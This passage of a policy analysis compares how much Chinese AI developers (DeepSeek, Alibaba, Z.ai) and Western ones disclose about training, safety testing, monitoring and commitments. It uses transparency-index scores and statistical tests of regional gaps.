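| Kind of disclosure | Indicators | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | Mistral |
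|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Computing power, training methods, cost | 14 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Model design and access | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Risks and measures to reduce them | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Release | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Usage figures and impact | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
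| Model behavior and acceptable use | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Protections for developers and business customers | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 26 | 31 | 18 |

(Wan and colleagues print Meta's total as 28 in one passage, but their percentages add up to 31.)

DeepSeek scores slightly above the average for all 13 companies in two parts, with 11 of the 34 upstream points (the average is 9.2) and 14 of the 30 points for the model itself (the average is 13.8). Its entire shortfall is downstream, where it has 7 of 36 points, the lowest score of any company, against an average of 17.8. Alibaba is below average in all three parts, with 6, 12 and 8 points, but two-thirds of its shortfall is also downstream.

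Downstream information is scattered over many pages, so this is also where the team was most likely to miss something in Chinese. Wan and colleagues say that DeepSeek, like Anthropic, gave feedback on the report they had prepared about it. This was a further check, since a company reading its own draft has every reason to send a link that would earn it a point. They do not mention feedback from Alibaba, so Alibaba's downstream zeros are less certain than DeepSeek's.

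### Weights, methods and training data

The two Chinese companies do best on technical subjects. Both release their weights, and each scores three of the four points for basic model information, such as size and architecture. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral and xAI score none.

DeepSeek ranks third of the 13 companies for disclosure about computing power, behind IBM and Writer. Stanford CRFM's report on DeepSeek credits the company with disclosing that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and R1 on 512, and that the two stages together took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Some of these figures come from the supplement to DeepSeek's Nature paper. Meta disclosed the type of chip it used for Llama 4 but not the number, and published no technical report for the model.

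DeepSeek still received a zero for total computation. It does not state the figure, though outsiders can estimate it from the chip-hours or from the model's size and training data. Chinese sources would change the score only if one of them gave the number.

Nearly all developers disclose little about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* shows what Alibaba did and did not disclose about Qwen 3, and the next table compares those disclosures with DeepSeek's.

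| Indicator | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| How it acquires data | 0: does not separate its own web crawling from existing datasets | 0: leaves the sources of its pretraining data unclear |
| Sources of licensed data | 0: names none | 0: names none |
| Sources and purpose of synthetic data | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Methods and purpose of data processing | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Techniques of data processing | 0: no details | 0: no details |
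| Amount of data | 1: 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, plus later stages | 1: about 36 trillion tokens |

A company can score zero for licensed data even when a search finds evidence of a licensing deal. For Alibaba, the team cites a page on the website of CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, about an apparent deal with China Media Group. Alibaba's own documents do not mention any such deal, so the team gave no points. The Western companies do little better, and only IBM names the sources of its licensed data.

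Most of Alibaba's other scores of zero for training data are based on its English technical report. For example, the report says Alibaba labeled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety, but does not explain how the company then filtered them. A Chinese document could explain the filtering, but it would be odd for Alibaba to explain this only in Chinese after writing the rest of its technical account in English.

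DeepSeek earned its two points for data processing with the statement to users that it published as China's labeling rules took effect. DeepSeek wrote the statement largely to meet Chinese requirements, but it also counted in an American index, presumably because there was an English version.

### Safety evaluations and outside testing

Few companies anywhere publish the results of risk tests when they release a model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for this. DeepSeek earned one point for listing the risks it considers, as Meta did, and another for listing the measures it took in the later stages of training. Alibaba earned none of the ten points for risks and mitigations.

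DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in a Nature paper in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The paper reports tests on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rates the model's own safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's external risk controls. The Transparency Index requires companies to disclose such results at the time of release, so DeepSeek could not earn that point with the paper. Its zero therefore does not mean that it published no safety tests. Misreading the score that way would not be a language problem, because the paper is in English.

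Neither Chinese company names an outside party that it hired to evaluate risks. Google, Meta and xAI do not either, so the difference is between a handful of companies and everyone else. The Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, likewise found published internal safety results for only five of 30 agents and third-party testing for three. Even if none of those five agents were Chinese, that would prove little, because five agents drawn at random from the 30 would include no Chinese agents 37% of the time.

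The Future of Life Institute graded more harshly in July 2026, giving Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. Mistral also received an F, xAI a D- and Meta a D+. The institute credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about how prone its models are to misaligned behavior, and described the company's two-layer safety strategy, with one layer run by the Qwen team and the other by Alibaba's security team. Of the three Chinese developers' grades, Z.ai's is the hardest to attribute to missing documents, because the company had answered the institute's survey.

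Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI published a framework for severe risks in July 2025. It defines "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as earlier warnings. The laboratory also published tests of recent models for risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. All this material is available in English. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. These companies had a Chinese example to follow, and if they had also published frameworks in English, the language barrier would not have hidden them.

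### Usage policies, monitoring and whistleblowing

Chinese and Western developers differ little in what they disclose about their rules for users. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index state which uses they prohibit. DeepSeek and Alibaba have three of the five points for acceptable use policies, the same as OpenAI and Mistral and one more than Meta. DeepSeek also has three of the four points for describing how its model should behave, the same as Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Mistral has none. Companies need terms of use wherever they operate, and Wan and colleagues observe that transparency is generally high on legally required and user-facing subjects.

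After release, the picture changes. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no points for monitoring, which covers seven things:

- a reward program for people who find flaws in the model;
- a process for reporting flaws;
- legal protection for researchers who test the model in good faith;
- a protocol for reporting security incidents;
- a protocol for reporting misuse;
- work with governments after release;
- a way for users to give feedback, with a summary of what they said.

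Wan and colleagues concede that some of their indicators may reflect a Western idea of accountability. They suggest that Chinese companies may have other ways of working with their government. If so, the zero for government coordination could misrepresent the companies' conduct. This argument is weaker for the other six zeros, because those indicators have no obvious connection to any country's political system.

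These are also the indicators on which a further search in Chinese is most likely to find something. Large internet companies often handle reports of security flaws through a separate department with its own website, which might not mention Qwen. An index team would then have to check whether the company's bug-reporting program covers AI models, since a reward for finding bugs in a shopping app would not earn the point.

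The published results do not show directly which companies have a whistleblower policy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral each have one of the three accountability points, which cover whistleblowing, commitments to governments and a body that reviews models before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba must have earned theirs on the same indicator, because Alibaba outscores DeepSeek on only three indicators, none of them in accountability. That indicator is unlikely to be whistleblowing, because the Future of Life Institute told Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2026 to establish and publicize a whistleblower policy.

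Anthropic has all three accountability points and Meta has none. By July 2026 the institute considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Western companies therefore differ from each other on this subject about as much as they differ from Chinese companies.

### One framework among five Chinese agents

The most quoted regional result comes from the Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues found a safety or trust framework for 15 of the 30 agents, but for only one of the five Chinese agents, Z.ai's AutoGLM. The rate was therefore 20% for the Chinese agents and 56% (14 of 25) for the others.

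With only five Chinese agents, a gap of this size could be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability. Suppose that 15 of the 30 agents have a framework and that someone picks five agents at random. The chance of picking at most one with a framework is:

p = [C(15,5) + 15 × C(15,4)] ÷ C(30,5) = (3,003 + 20,475) ÷ 142,506 ≈ 0.16

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The first term covers draws with no framework, and the second covers draws with exactly one. A random draw would look at least this bad for the Chinese agents about one time in six, so chance can't be ruled out.

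The total of 15 may be too low, however. Staufer and colleagues list ten agents without any framework documentation, which leaves five that fall into neither group. The paper does not explain them. The result depends on how many of the five count as having a framework:

| Unclear entries that count | Agents with a framework | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.09 |
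| 3 | 18 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.03 |

At least four of the five would have to count for p to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. A single change on the Chinese side would affect p more. If Alibaba were credited for a content moderation guide, as Z.ai apparently was, two of the five Chinese agents would have a framework and p would rise to about 0.43.

The test also treats the agents as independent, which they are not. The AI Agent Index site lists five products from OpenAI, three from Google and two each from Anthropic and Perplexity, so one company-wide framework can count several times. The five Chinese agents come from five companies, and the other 25 come from 17.

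OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have frameworks, so their ten products probably account for ten of the 14 frameworks outside China. If the other four belong to different companies, seven of the 17 non-Chinese companies have a framework (41%), and p rises to about 0.38. Even if all five unclear entries count and each belongs to a different company, p is about 0.07. The evidence for a regional gap in frameworks is therefore weak when each company is counted only once.

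### The gap in compliance standards

The gap in compliance with existing standards is much harder to attribute to chance. Only five of the 30 agents have no standards documented, and four of those five are Chinese:

p = [C(5,4) × 25 + 1] ÷ C(30,5) = 126 ÷ 142,506 ≈ 0.0009

Counting companies instead of agents raises p only to about 0.003. The type of product does not explain the difference either. Companies that sell to businesses have the most reason to advertise certificates, and 13 of the 25 non-Chinese agents are enterprise products, while none of the Chinese agents is. With those 13 removed, p is still no higher than 0.01.

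The standards themselves are a better explanation. Those Staufer and colleagues found most often include SOC 2, an audit report that American business customers commonly request, and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home has little reason to obtain either. ISO 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI, are international, so their absence means somewhat more.

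Z.ai's only entry in this field is its filings with the Chinese authorities. Counting such filings for all five companies could close the gap, while counting them for none would reduce the Chinese total from one to zero. The p-value of 0.0009 is strong evidence that Chinese developers document fewer of the certificates that Western buyers want, but it is not evidence that they comply with fewer rules.

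### What companies promised in Seoul and in China

Chinese companies have made public promises about severe risks. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared these with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed in Seoul that May. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, although the organizers had approached others.

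Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found the texts similar and in places identical. Signatories of both promise to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety.

The important difference is in risk thresholds. The Seoul signatories promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, decide in advance what to do if a model came close to them, and publish a framework for this by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Chinese commitments emphasize data and infrastructure security and precautions for open-source models more. Singer suggests that thresholds may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show its support for AI.

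So DeepSeek's failure to publish thresholds did not break the Chinese commitments. DeepSeek partly kept its promise to be open about capabilities and limits by publishing its user statement and its Nature paper. It is harder for outsiders to check whether it kept its promise of red teaming.

Z.ai has less excuse for lacking a framework, since it signed both sets of commitments. More than a year after the Paris deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the company. The institute told Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, to publish a full framework too. xAI, another signatory, published one, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. One Chinese, one French and one American signatory therefore lacked an adequate framework, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparatively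 detailed ones.

The Chinese commitments could still lead to more disclosure. China's industry ministry guides the industry alliance behind them. According to Singer, recommendations and a joint pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary promise may become a legal duty a few years later, though that duty might be to report to officials rather than to the public.

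### Region and its rivals

Companies in different countries also differ in what they sell, how they release their models and whether they cooperate with researchers. The Transparency Index lets readers compare the two Chinese companies, which average 29 points, with several groups of companies that resemble them in some way.

| Comparison group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Also have open weights and do not sell mainly to business | Meta | 31 |
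| Also serve both consumers and developers | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30.8 |
| The American companies in that group | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | 34 |
| Also did not write their own report | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 23 |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 38.4 |
| Sell mainly to business | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68 |

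Having business customers seems to matter most to how much a company discloses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and therefore wants to know about data, tests and safeguards. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Among companies that also serve consumers and developers, the Chinese companies are less than two points behind.

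Among companies that did not write their own reports, the Chinese ones score six points higher. This comparison removes the advantage of reporting, but a company that refuses to write a report may be more secretive in general, in which case the index should count its refusal. Wan and colleagues found some evidence for this in six indicators that anyone can check from public material, on which the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

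Open weights help disclosure on technical subjects but guarantee little disclosure on others. The five companies with open flagship models average 50 points and the other eight about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three companies with open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average below 30.

Company size explains almost none of the difference in scores. The six established technology companies have an average final score of 41.0 points, and the seven start-ups average 40.4. The paper reports a wider gap, which does not match its own scores. Of the two Chinese companies, Alibaba is far larger than DeepSeek but scored six points lower.

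Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is harder to separate from region, because all five members in the index are American. They score slightly better than other companies on downstream subjects, where the Chinese companies are weakest. The Forum may encourage policies on these subjects, or its members may have the staff to write them. Mistral and xAI, which are not members, score well below the Chinese average.

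These groups are tiny and overlap, so it is impossible to calculate precisely how much of the gap each cause explains. There is also some evidence of a common Chinese pattern. DeepSeek shares 23 of Alibaba's 26 points, while Meta shares only 16. Some of that similarity could come from the search, because the same Chinese-speaking author annotated Alibaba's and DeepSeek's non-English material. But Chinese companies also share regulators, customers and rivals, which probably affects what they publish.

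Individual companies' scores have changed by far more than the regional gap. Mistral fell from 55 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. More than half of the indicators were new in 2025, which explains part of the decline, but IBM rose from 64 to 95 on the same new list. Mistral lost 15 points on upstream subjects alone, and its flagship model went from open to closed weights.

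Mistral is the clearest counterexample to a division between Chinese and Western developers. In the July 2026 Safety Index, it scored no higher than Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek in any of the six domains. It operates under European law and signed the EU's code of practice, yet it publishes less about training data and computing power than either of the two Chinese companies in the Transparency Index.

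xAI makes the same point from the United States. It scored 14 for transparency, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute placed it with Meta and the three Chinese companies in a tier well below the leaders. The institute's 2026 edition, which failed one company each from the United States, China and Europe, called inadequate safety a global problem and not a regional one. But the three companies at the top are all American, so region still matters for who leads.

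A regional difference is most plausible in downstream disclosure. DeepSeek has 7 points and Alibaba 8, but xAI also has 8 and Midjourney 9. Mistral and Meta each have 12. The Chinese companies are at the bottom of this list, but their scores are too close to those of xAI and Midjourney to make them a separate group.

The p-value for the framework gap can depend heavily on how a single agent is classified. The Agent Index counts Manus, which has Chinese origins, under the Cayman Islands. Assuming 15 of the 30 agents have a framework, moving Manus to the Chinese group would lower p from 0.16 to 0.08 if Manus has none, and raise it to 0.33 if it has one.
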